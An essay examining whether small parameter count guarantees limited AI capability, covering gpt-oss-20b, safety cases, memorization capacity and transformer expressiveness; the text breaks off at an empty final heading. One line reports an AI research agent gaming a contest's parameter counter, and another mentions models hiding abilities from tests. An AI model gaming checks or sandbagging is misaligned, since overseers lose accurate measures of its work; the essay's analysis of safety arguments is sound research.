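# Small parameter count as a guarantee of limited AI capability

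## The argument that a small model cannot be dangerous

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by multiplying and adding long arrays of numbers. Training adjusts most of those numbers until the outputs become useful. Each adjustable number is called a parameter, or weight, and researchers usually state a model's size as its parameter count. A trained network stores what it has learned in its parameters, so a compact specialist model, one built or adapted for a single domain or task, would seem to have too few of them to hold the broad or dangerous abilities that people fear in larger systems.

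The conclusion would be convenient if it were true, because an outsider with a model's file can count its parameters in minutes, before anyone has used it. Lawmakers could exempt models below a certain count, and developers could cite the count to regulators as evidence of safety. The inference also fits experience, since larger models have generally been more capable. Whether small size can guarantee limited capability depends first on what "size" means.

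### What the parameter count measures

In August 2025, OpenAI released the language model gpt-oss-20b, whose parameters anyone can download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two parameter counts for it. The model stores 20.91 billion parameters, hence the "20b" in its name, but uses only 3.61 billion of them for any one token (a word or piece of a word).

The gap comes from the model's mixture-of-experts design. Each of its 24 layers contains 32 alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing component picks four of them for each token. The experts hold 19.12 billion parameters in all, so one eighth of that, about 2.39 billion, is used at a time. Attention (the part that relates tokens to one another) adds 0.64 billion, and turning the result back into a token adds about 0.58 billion, which brings the active parameters to 3.61 billion. Active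 parameters are a good guide to how much arithmetic the model performs for each token. But the next token may go to different experts, so an argument about how much the model can hold should use the total parameter count, which is almost six times larger.

Models with the same number of parameters can contain different amounts of data, because they can differ in precision, the number of bits used to store each parameter. OpenAI quantized the model's experts, lowering their precision to 4.25 bits per parameter. The whole model takes up 12.8 GiB and runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory. At 16 bits per parameter, the same 20.91 billion parameters would take up about 39 GiB, three times as much, though size alone doesn't show how much of that data is useful.

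Neither count nor precision shows how much computation went into finding the parameters. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer spends on training, and some rules use it as a stand-in for size. OpenAI gives chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 processor instead, which is a rough proxy. Set beside its larger sibling, gpt-oss-120b, the small model is smaller by a different factor on every measure:

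| Measure | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 20.91 billion | 116.83 billion | 5.6 |
| Active parameters | 3.61 billion | 5.13 billion | 1.4 |
| File size | 12.8 GiB | 60.8 GiB | 4.8 |
| Training time (H100-hours) | over 0.2 million | 2.1 million | almost 10 |

A model's parameter count is fixed once training ends, but its performance also depends on test-time compute, the computation spent while it answers. Users of gpt-oss-20b can set its reasoning to low, medium or high, and a higher setting makes it write out a longer chain of intermediate steps before it answers. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students, the model answered 37.1% of the problems correctly at the low setting and 91.7% at the high one, with the same parameters at the same precision and without any tools. At the high setting, it wrote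 an average of more than 20,000 tokens per problem. Contest mathematics is a favorable case for long reasoning, and the gains elsewhere were smaller.

### Where the argument comes from

Most of the material for the size argument comes from proposals to limit AI, though these proposals seldom make the argument in full. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who argues against building artificial general intelligence (AGI), classifies AI systems by whether they are autonomous, general and capable. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, he describes AGI as having all three properties. Among the "least problematic" systems he lists an auction-bidding bot, the Go program AlphaGo, and a small language model, which he calls "general but not autonomous or capable".

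Aguirre treats the small language model as general, so his description does not support the idea that small models are narrow. He counts it as a low risk because it is weak and does not act by itself. He also warns that calling a system a tool does not make it safe. A chainsaw, which he compares with a pet tiger, is not inherently unsafe, but nobody would call it harmless.

*Bounded AI might be viable*, a post Mateusz wrote at the research organization Convergence Analysis, describes a Bounded AI as a system that can have large effects, but only within a chosen domain and under constraints that prevent large damage there. An AI is unbounded if nobody can justify an upper limit on its capability that would rule out catastrophe. A harmless system can still count as unbounded if no one has a good reason to believe it is harmless.

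The post mentions size in only one sentence. Mateusz observes that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did worse than the earlier GPT-4o on some language-understanding tasks, and infers that "for a given effective model size" competence in one domain comes partly at the expense of competence in another. If that is right, a small model trained hard for one job would have little capacity left for anything else. But the evidence is thin, because the two models were trained differently and o1's losses were marginal and limited to a few tasks. Even if the trade-off is real, it implies only that a small model cannot be excellent at everything, and the model could still be excellent at something harmful.

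The political version comes from ControlAI, an organization that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Its plan *A Narrow Path*, published in 2024, sets four safety conditions: no AIs improving AIs, no AIs capable of breaking out of their environment, no unbounded AIs, and a limit on general intelligence that keeps systems below superhuman level. ControlAI's shorter policy brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, explains the third condition as a ban on developing or deploying systems without a safety case, meaning a robust argument for why the AI "won't use the capabilities of concern". ControlAI wants its prohibitions to apply to models below the regulatory compute thresholds too, so small models would not be exempt. The third condition has drawn little criticism. starship006 (2024), a blogger who criticized the plan as too costly, argued against the ban on AIs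 improving AIs but called the ban on unbounded AIs reasonable.

In *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, ControlAI's Andrea Miotti compared AI with bridges and nuclear power plants, whose engineers calculate before construction what load or pressure the structure will withstand. He thought developers could already do something similar for certain AI systems. One of his examples was a network that looks for cancer in medical images. Because it was trained only on such images, can output only text, and isn't connected to anything that runs code, its developer can be fairly confident that it will not hack other computers. Another was AlphaFold, which outputs only predictions of protein structures. These reasons concern training data, outputs and access, not parameter count. Miotti also rejected the suggestion that "bounded"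 simply means "narrow", and said that a general system could in principle be bounded too, for instance if its developer could show that it had learned no chemistry.

A developer who has to justify an upper limit on a model's capability may still cite its size, because that is the easiest reason to give. The parameter count is already known, while the model's data, outputs and access all have to be investigated.

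### Inability from tests and inability from size

The argument that a small model cannot be dangerous is a kind of inability argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines an inability argument as one that shows that AI systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe in any plausible setting, even with every restriction removed. In the paper's example, a diamond is safe because the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet. A control argument would instead depend on the robber being in jail, and a trustworthiness argument on his being honest.

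The usual inability argument rests on tests. A red team, a group that plays the part of the attacker, first works out how users or the AI systems themselves could bring about the unacceptable outcome. It then designs proxy tasks, safer exercises chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the real strategy. Developers fine-tune the system by training it further on examples of success at these tasks, then check that it still fails. For the argument to hold, fine-tuning must also reliably bring out whatever ability is there, the system must remain incapable while it learns or while people modify it, and the red team must be about as resourceful as real attackers.

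OpenAI followed roughly this pattern with gpt-oss-120b. It trained versions of the model to be as harmful as it could make them in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity. Based on the results, its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that these versions did not reach the level OpenAI classes as High capability in either area.

An argument from size would infer inability from the structure of the model, without testing it, just as one can infer from a bottle's volume that it does not contain two liters. This would avoid some weaknesses of testing. Clymer and colleagues point out that a model can perform much better when someone prompts it carefully, and that more advanced systems might deliberately hide what they can do. A parameter count stays the same however anyone prompts the model, and no model can disguise it. The closest that Clymer and colleagues come to the size argument is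 to suggest that developers forecast ability from the past relationship between training compute and capability, as a way to estimate a safety margin alongside tests.

### The four premises

Two terms need fixing before the argument can be set out. General competence is the ability to do, or quickly learn, a wide range of tasks that the developer did not choose. Dangerous competence is any ability, general or narrow, that is sufficient to cause severe harm. The argument then runs:

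1. A model with few parameters holds little information.
2. General or dangerous competence needs more information than that.
3. A deployed system can do only what its parameters hold.
4. A system without general competence is not dangerous.

It follows that a small enough model has limited capabilities. This argument has two versions. In one, dangerous competence itself requires more information than a small model can hold, so the fourth premise is unnecessary. In the other, only general competence requires that much, and the fourth premise is needed to infer that a model without general competence is not dangerous.

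The claim that few parameters hold little information is the strongest of the four, since a finite file has a finite capacity. But that capacity may not be small. At 12.8 GiB, gpt-oss-20b takes up as much space as about ten thousand long books in plain text, and nobody has shown that a dangerous ability requires that much information.

It is much harder to show that general or dangerous competence needs more than a given amount of information. Counting bits gives an upper limit on what a model holds, but this premise requires a lower limit on what an ability needs, which means ruling out every more compact way of having it. One small model with the ability would refute the premise, and the lack of it in other small models may only reflect how they have been trained so far. OpenAI's comparison of its two gpt-oss models is mixed. At the high reasoning setting, gpt-oss-20b nearly matched the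 larger gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 AIME, with 91.7% against 92.5%. It scored lower on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 80.1%), and OpenAI attributes the gap on such knowledge-related tasks to its smaller size. On the harder portion of HealthBench, a test built from realistic medical conversations, it scored 10.8% against 30.0%. Size clearly matters for those tasks, but the premise requires it to matter for every ability that could do severe harm.

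The premise that a deployed system can do only what its parameters hold does not distinguish the model from the system built around it. Mateusz writes in a post that the same model may gain abilities when a developer places it inside a larger system, and that the effects of the joint system are what matter. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to search the web and run Python code, and it describes the browsing tool as a way for them to get information beyond what they learned in training. Such a system can therefore use information that its parameters do not contain.

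Mateusz gives reason to doubt the remaining step, from "not general" to "not dangerous". The post calls a domain high-risk when the abilities that produce great benefits there are hard to separate from those that could cause unacceptable damage, and it gives medical research as an example. One of its imagined Bounded AIs is a laboratory assistant that searches for drug candidates and tests them. This assistant would not be allowed to model human psychology well or to have the engineering skill to copy itself elsewhere. But narrowness does not remove one of the dangers the post names, a drug with disastrous consequences, because that danger lies within the assistant's own specialty. The post's proposed remedy is for a trustworthy outside party to check every experiment before it happens.

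### What a guarantee would require

Aguirre takes his standard for the word "guarantee" from other safety-critical fields. It requires a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Clymer and colleagues ask for something similar in a safety case, and mention 0.1% over a stated period of use as a possible limit. The size argument appears to offer more than a low probability, because it appeals to a physical limit. Conservation of energy, for example, prevents a sealed laptop battery that stores 50 watt-hours from delivering 60, whether its owner runs a lamp or a motor from it, drains it in an hour or over a month, or rewires the laptop. The battery's designer can rely on that limit without considering every possible use.

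A limit on a laptop battery's capacity is useful for safety only because the energy it stores and the harm it could do can be measured in the same unit. Engineers know roughly how much energy it takes to boil a cup of water or set fire to a curtain, and can compare that with what the battery holds. No one knows how many parameters or gigabytes it takes to design a pathogen or break into a bank, so we can't infer a limit on damage from a limit on a model's size. The comparison also fails once the laptop is plugged into the wall and can draw more energy than its battery holds. Similarly, a model with a web browser can use information that isn't stored in its parameters.

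Small size guarantees limited capability only if the limit holds for every input, including those no tester thought of. The argument is strongest on this point, because a model's capacity does not depend on the question it is given. But the amount of reasoning varies with use, and the range of AIME scores, from 37.1% to 91.7%, shows how much measured ability can change while capacity stays the same.

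The guarantee would also have to hold after the model is modified. OpenAI acknowledges that once it has released a model's parameters, determined attackers could fine-tune it for harm, and the company could neither add safeguards nor revoke access. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the values of the parameters but not their number, so a true limit on capacity would survive it. The model's specialization may not. If a model devotes most of its capacity to protein structures, someone can retrain it to use that capacity for something else. Its size then offers protection only if the dangerous ability would not fit even when the whole model is devoted to it, which is a far stronger claim than that the specialized model has no spare capacity.

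The remaining difficulty is that small models may become more capable over time. Clymer and colleagues think GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they find it hard to rule out that later additions, such as better software around a model, could make an AI system dangerous. They therefore want inability arguments to show a large margin of safety. A trained model does not grow on its own, but a rule about all models under some number of parameters also covers future models, including those trained by methods not yet invented. Aguirre expects that caps on computation would push companies to invest in improving smaller systems, and a limit based on what small systems can do today would become less reliable as those systems improved.

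## How much information a given number of parameters can hold

A model with P parameters at b bits each is a string of bP bits. Each bit is 0 or 1, so there are 2^(bP) possible strings. The trained model must be one of these, regardless of the training data or how long training lasts. The gpt-oss-20b file is about 110 billion bits long, so at most about 2^(110 billion) different models could exist in that format.

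The premise that few parameters hold little information rests on this counting bound. Suppose a network has to learn the birthdays of N people, each equally likely to fall on any of 365 days. There are 365^N possible lists of birthdays. If the network can learn any of these lists perfectly, different lists must produce different parameters, because identical parameters would give identical answers. So 2^(bP) must be at least 365^N. Taking logarithms gives bP ≥ N × log2(365), or about 8.5 bits per birthday. A million birthdays therefore need about 8.5 million bits, which means at least 1.06 million parameters at 8 bits each.

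Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, extend the argument to networks that make mistakes. A fact with T equally likely answers counts as log2(pT) bits if the network gives the right answer with probability p. A network that guesses birthdays at random has p = 1/365, so each birthday counts as 0 bits. If the network is right half the time, each birthday counts as about 7.5 bits.

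The proof requires the facts to be random, because a programmer could write a particular list of birthdays into the code around the network, and a model with no trainable parameters would then answer perfectly. Anyone who relies on a parameter count therefore has to check that the rest of the software has no such information built in.

The bound also applies only to facts that must be stored because they can't be worked out from other information. A file that contains a rule for multiplication can produce a multiplication table of any length without getting larger.

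### Why precision matters

Counting parameters gives no limit unless each parameter has a finite number of bits. The usual way to show this is with the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension. A family of classifiers that label points as plus or minus shatters a set of N points if, for each of the 2^N ways to label them, some classifier in the family produces those labels. *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* (2022) defines the VC dimension as the size of the largest set that the family shatters. If the family shatters sets of unlimited size, its VC dimension is infinite.

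The classifier sign(sin(ax)) has a single parameter, a, and an infinite VC dimension. For any number of the points x = 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and any choice of plus and minus labels, some value of a reproduces the labels. That value is π times a binary fraction whose digits after the point are the labels in order, with 0 for plus and 1 for minus, followed by a final 1. For the labels plus, minus, minus, a is π times the binary fraction 0.0111.

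Multiplying a binary fraction by 2 moves its digits one place to the left. At the third point, x = 8, the product ax is therefore π times the binary number 11.1, whose whole part ends in the third label. The sine of π times a number is positive when the number's whole part is even and negative when it is odd. Here the whole part is odd, so the classifier correctly returns a minus. The same method works for a million points because a real number can have a million digits.

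At 16 bits, however, the parameter a can take only 65,536 values, so the family has at most 65,536 members and cannot shatter more than 16 points. In general, a family of models with P parameters of b bits each has a VC dimension of at most bP, which is the same as the counting bound.

Many ordinary neural networks use piecewise linear activation functions, which are made of straight segments and applied to each number between layers. As the parameters vary, the output of such a network can switch between plus and minus only a limited number of times, even if the parameters have unlimited precision, whereas a sine switches forever. Bartlett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the VC dimension of such a network with W parameters in L layers grows no faster than W × L × log W, up to a constant factor.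 This limit is finite but depends on depth as well as parameter count. The size of the file in bits is a simpler limit that holds for any architecture.

### How much training actually stores

The counting bound is an upper limit, and trained models may store much less. To measure the gap, researchers train models on random data whose information content they know exactly.

In their main experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li invented biographies for up to ten million people. They drew each person's gender, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer at random, for a total of 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. They then trained language models with one million to half a billion parameters from scratch on English sentences stating these facts, and used each model's prediction errors to calculate how many bits it had stored.

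When every fact appeared 1,000 times during training, the best models stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. The figure was nearly the same for three common model designs. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people in the training data, the models could answer questions about the other half. Accuracy dropped noticeably only in models that were already storing as much as they could.

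Allen-Zhu and Li trained these models at 16 bits per parameter. Quantizing them to 8 bits halved the file size but made almost no difference to how much the models stored. Quantizing them to 4 bits reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. An 8-bit model cannot store more than 8 bits per parameter, so the 2 bits they measured are a quarter of the theoretical maximum.

They also tested mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts per layer, which used only 8.8% of their parameters for any one token. Counting all parameters, ordinary models stored only 1.3 times as much information per parameter as these did, which supports using the total count to measure capacity.

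In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained networks with the GPT-2 architecture, ranging from about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, for a million steps each. Each training example was a meaningless sequence of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence carried 704. The researchers measured memorization as the size of the dataset in bits minus the number of bits needed to encode it using the model's predictions. As the datasets grew, memorization rose and then leveled off at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

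Part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits may arise because Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts their models learned, although the models also had to learn the English sentences containing those facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues with its own family of models and got an even lower figure, 0.78 bits per parameter.

These measurements are lower bounds. Morris and colleagues describe theirs that way because the training procedure may not find the best possible parameters, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* includes a similar caveat. A developer who multiplies a parameter count by 2 bits and calls the result the most that the model could hold is therefore mistaken, because the measurements show only that training can store at least that much. A better method might store more, and the only proven ceiling is the full precision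 of the parameters, which is several times higher.

Models can also store much less, depending on their training data. When facts appeared 100 times instead of 1,000, Allen-Zhu and Li's models held about 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was other random biographies, used to represent junk, the capacity for the useful facts fell by a further factor of 20. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced that loss to a factor of 2. Developers can therefore fit more into a small model by choosing clean data and repeating it often, and builders of specialist models are well placed to do both.

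### Obscure facts in models of different sizes

Commercial models learn from messy text and aren't designed to fill every parameter with facts. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI (and not Allen-Zhu's co-author), measured how factual recall varies with size in real models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes his test of 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 per tier. GPT-5 wrote 401 questions, mostly easy ones. Another 557 came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and many of these ask when a museum, bridge or town was founded. A further 345 ask for a particular computer scientist's research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author associated with them. The remaining 97 are manual or supplementary additions.

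Six reference models, ranging from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, determined the tiers. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third reference model answered it correctly and the second did not. The seventh tier contains the questions that none of the six answered correctly.

Li left out questions that a model could answer by applying a rule or doing arithmetic, to separate stored facts from procedural skill. Procedural skill includes abilities such as reasoning, parsing and following instructions, which apply to inputs the model has never seen. Li argues that better training can fit procedural skill into fewer parameters, but storing a founding year that could be any of about 500 years takes about 9 bits no matter how capable the model is.

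Li compared scores with size for 93 models that have published parameter counts, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion. Accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the parameter count, by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Size alone accounted for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). Li's published estimates imply that the line gives about 24% for a model with one billion parameters and about 72% for one with a trillion. Among mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicted scores better than the active count did (R² of 0.67 against 0.41), which agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment.

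Longer reasoning improved recall far less than it had improved gpt-oss-20b's results in contest mathematics. Li compared 30 models with and without an extended thinking mode. Thinking raised the score by 2.3 points on average but did not help on the most obscure questions.

Li also used the questions to test the Densing Law, the claim that ability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If the law held for stored facts, scores for models of a fixed size should have risen about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, they rose 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33). On the reasoning-heavy GPQA Diamond questions, scores for models of a given size rose about 2 points a month.

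The test has serious limits. Li is the only author, and an AI coding agent carried out the planning, experiments and writing under his direction. Li admitted that he had published the first version too early, after about four days of work and without outside review. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reproduced that version and found two main faults. Contrary to the paper's description, the code raised negative scores to zero, which inflated the scores of small models that guessed wrongly. They also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions, or 9.4%, as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both faults cut the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion.

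Li's revised version stopped penalizing wrong answers and removed 89 faulty questions. It puts GPT-5.5 at about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Its estimates could generally be about three times too high or too low. For this topic, the slope and the trend over time matter more than any one model's undisclosed size. The finding of no gain over time held in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC made, including separate adjustments for each developer and each model family.

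Refusals distort the scores too, because the test counts "I don't know" as a failure even if the model has stored the answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%. On fifth-tier questions, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the time, against 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Li suspects that most of the drop in score reflects a policy of refusing rather than a loss of knowledge. A low score therefore does not prove that a fact is absent from the parameters, and retraining the model to answer might recover it.

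The flat trend over time fits the view that facts cannot be compressed, but it could also reflect developers' choices about what to store. They may see little commercial value in teaching a model the founding years of obscure towns. If so, small models could hold more obscure facts than they do now without exceeding the counting bound.

Li's questions also cover many subjects, so a low score is good evidence that a model lacks broad factual knowledge. But a specialist model could fail almost all the questions and still know its own field in detail.

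### A library in one billion parameters

A model with one billion parameters is small by current standards. At 2 bits per parameter, it holds two billion bits, or 250 megabytes. Plain text usually takes up eight bits per character, but a good compressor needs far fewer because English is so predictable. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, an estimate that goes back to Claude Shannon's experiments around 1950, in which people guessed the next letter of a text. A book of a million characters, the length of a substantial textbook, then contains about a million bits of information. Allen-Zhu and Li assume that textbooks average 160,000 words, which is close to a million characters with spaces.

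The model could therefore hold about 2,000 such books, and one textbook would take up 0.05% of it. The other figures for bits per parameter change the number of books but not the conclusion:

| Bits per parameter | Basis | Capacity of one billion parameters | Books of a million characters | Share taken by one book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 98 MB | 780 | 0.13% |
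| 2 | Allen-Zhu and Li | 250 MB | 2,000 | 0.05% |
| 3.6 | Morris and colleagues | 450 MB | 3,600 | 0.03% |
| 8 | Ceiling at 8-bit precision | 1,000 MB | 8,000 | 0.01% |
| 16 | Ceiling at 16-bit precision | 2,000 MB | 16,000 | 0.006% |

By the same arithmetic, a model with a billion parameters cannot memorize all of English Wikipedia, which had about 4.5 billion words, or some 27 billion characters, in February 2024. At one bit per character, the text would take up 27 billion bits, but the model could hold at most 16 billion, even at the ceiling of 16 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold about 7% of the text.

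Storing only the facts would take less space than storing the text, but estimates of how much less differ widely. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English-language textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so a model with 7 billion parameters could hold all of it. Li cites other researchers' estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters. On either estimate, a model with one billion parameters would have to leave out most of what an encyclopedia and a general library contain.

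By contrast, a specialist library of two hundred textbooks on one branch of chemistry or computer security would take up a tenth of the model at 2 bits per parameter. The model also needs capacity for grammar, vocabulary and procedural skill, and nobody has measured how much. But even if those took up half of the model, the rest could hold a thousand such textbooks.

A poorly trained model would store less, but still a substantial amount. In Allen-Zhu and Li's worst case, where each useful fact appeared only 100 times and the training data contained seven times as much junk as useful text, capacity fell to about 0.05 bits per parameter. At that rate, a billion parameters would hold about fifty textbooks, which is still more than most students of a subject ever read.

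A model with few parameters is unlikely to have broad factual knowledge unless it can look facts up elsewhere, but it could still contain the literature of one dangerous field. At 2 bits per parameter, a developer relying on size alone to exclude a single textbook would have to keep the model below about half a million parameters, far smaller than the smallest model in Li's comparison.

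## Whether general reasoning needs a minimum number of parameters

A procedural skill, unlike a store of facts, can cover any number of cases without taking up more space. A table of the sums of all 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers would take up more than 10^21 bits. Yet a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can add such numbers with a handful of parameters.

In AdderBoard, a public contest that Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains, entrants try to build the smallest transformer that does these additions with at least 99% accuracy. By April 2026 the smallest entry had 10 parameters and made no mistakes on the test set of 10,000 random pairs. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI research agent that got down to 5 parameters and still got all 10,010 test additions right. The contest counts a number once even if it appears in several places, and it doesn't count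 fixed position signals, which the five-parameter design relies on. Part of the solution is therefore in the architecture and isn't counted. In its next session the agent gamed the parameter counter itself.

Addition is a single narrow skill. The harder question is whether a small model could hold general competence.

### Short programs with unlimited range

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each combination of internal state and symbol under the head, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine if its tape contains that machine's rules and input.

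Universal Turing machines can be tiny. Neary and Woods (2011), in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, trace the search for the smallest one to a question Claude Shannon considered in 1956. In 1962 Marvin Minsky found one with 7 states and 4 symbols, so its table has 28 entries. Each entry specifies either one of 56 actions (7 states × 4 symbols × 2 directions) or a halt, which takes about 5.8 bits. The whole table takes about 163 bits, which would fit in eleven 16-bit parameters.

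Neary and Woods showed that small universal machines need not be exponentially slow, as the smallest ones had seemed to be for decades. If they had to be that slow, small programs would be universal in theory but not in practice. To imitate t steps of another machine, machines of Minsky's type need a number of steps that grows roughly as t^4, and somewhat larger ones need only about t^2. Neary and Woods conclude that there is little evidence for an exponential trade-off between program size and time or memory use.

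Minsky's machine can perform any computation, but it contains no knowledge. It needs a program from outside and a tape as long as the computation requires. A limit on the machine's size therefore does not limit what it can do once someone supplies the program.

### What intermediate steps add

A transformer is less powerful than a Turing machine, and much less so if it must answer immediately. Suppose someone repeatedly rearranges five cups, and the model has to work out their final order from a list of the rearrangements. If it answers immediately, it passes the whole list through a fixed number of layers, so the number of operations it can do one after another doesn't grow with the list. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) proves that a transformer with fixed depth and fixed precision can't solve this problem for lists of every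 length. If the model can write down the order of the cups after each rearrangement, it has to handle only one rearrangement at a time. The paper also proves that with T intermediate steps, such a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve.

They also trained transformers on the cup problem and two other tasks that seem to require serial work. Models that used intermediate steps succeeded once their number of layers passed a small threshold, while models that didn't either needed a great many layers or failed.

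Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, measured how much each additional step is worth. Let n be the length of the input and t(n) the number of intermediate tokens the model may write. Their main result places the set of solvable problems, CoT(t(n)), between two classes that computer scientists already understood:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²), ignoring logarithmic factors on the right.

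The left side means that some transformer can do anything a Turing machine can do in t(n) steps by writing t(n) tokens. The right side means that a Turing machine can imitate the transformer in roughly t(n)² steps. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer gains little from writing them. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the transformer can imitate any finite-state machine. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time, which is the usual definition of "efficiently solvable".

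The construction uses the written text as the tape. Each token records the symbol the imitated machine wrote and the direction its head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up the past movements to get the current position, looks for the last token written at that position, and reads its symbol. The transformer's size depends on the rule table of the machine it imitates, and the input can grow without adding parameters.

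*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez et al., 2019) proved that a transformer with a bounded number of parameters and no external memory can imitate any Turing machine, but the proof needs numerical precision that grows with the input. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) proved the same with both the number of parameters and the precision fixed, so only the context window, the stretch of text the model can see at once, has to grow. Applying this result to a universal Turing machine gives a single fixed-size transformer that can compute anything computable if the prompt contains the right program.

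Li and Wang add that the prompt need not contain a program. The transformer could simulate Levin's universal search, which runs all possible programs, gives the shorter ones more time, and checks their outputs until one solves the problem. This search is slower than the best program for the problem by only a constant factor, but that factor doubles with every bit of the best program's length. For a program 1,000 bits long, it is about 10^301. A tiny general problem-solver is therefore possible in theory but too slow to be useful. General reasoning requires a minimum size only if running time is also limited.

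### What the proofs assume

The proofs describe idealized models, and no two of them make quite the same assumptions.

| Assumption | Where it appears | Deployed models |
|---|---|---|
| The context window grows as long as the computation needs | Merrill and Sabharwal; Li and Wang | Fixed window, for example 256,000 tokens |
| Precision grows with the length of the text | *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*; Merrill and Sabharwal | Fixed, often 16 bits or fewer |
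| The vectors that represent tokens get longer as the text does | Li and colleagues | Fixed |
| Attention picks out exact positions and ignores the rest | Merrill and Sabharwal; Li and Wang | Attention spreads some weight over every token |
| A mathematician chooses the parameters | All four | Training finds the parameters |

Some of these assumptions are milder than they look. The construction in Moritz Brosamle and Stephan Eckstein's *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses ordinary softmax attention and requires precision that grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from a million steps to a trillion raises that quantity from about 4.3 to 5.3.

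The context window is a more serious matter. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that many proofs of Turing completeness describe a family of ever larger systems, while a company deploys one model with one window. What that model can compute depends on how the surrounding software handles a full window. If the software replaces old text with a summary, the system has only a constant amount of memory. If it slides the window along a growing text, memory grows in proportion to the input. With outside storage or a code interpreter, the system can become Turing complete. On this account, much of the computational power comes from software that isn't included in the parameter count.

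*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a fixed transformer with finite precision cannot do arithmetic on expressions of every length. Rounding makes its position signals repeat and turns small attention weights into zero. This is consistent with Li and Wang's result, because they adjust the position signals by a formula whenever they lengthen the window. The paper also shows that, under certain conditions on the training procedure and the allowed reasoning steps, training has zero probability of producing a transformer that is right at every length, even with unlimited precision. The effect of changing a single token on the model's output shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the text.

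These negative results don't support the size argument. They hold for a transformer of any fixed size, so a model with a trillion parameters fails the same test as one with a million. A model also doesn't need to pass this test to be useful, since even a person working by hand will make a mistake in a long enough sum.

### What training finds

The proofs show that suitable parameter values exist. Training starts from random values and adjusts them gradually to fit examples, and it is not guaranteed to reach the values chosen in the proofs. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) call relating such results to the behavior of real trained models a central challenge.

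AdderBoard shows the gap between hand-written and trained models by ranking them separately. In April 2026 the smallest hand-written adder had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62. The first trained entries, which Papailiopoulos got by giving the same prompt to two AI coding agents, had 6,080 and 1,644. Contestants then eliminated most of these parameters by improving training schedules and sharing parameters between parts of the network. Several researchers saw accuracy change sharply at about 800 parameters, which Papailiopoulos recorded as a "parameter cliff". Treating the cliff as the minimum size of an adder would overestimate that minimum by a factor of at least 13 for trained models and 80 for hand-written ones.

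### Abilities that seemed to need 100 billion parameters

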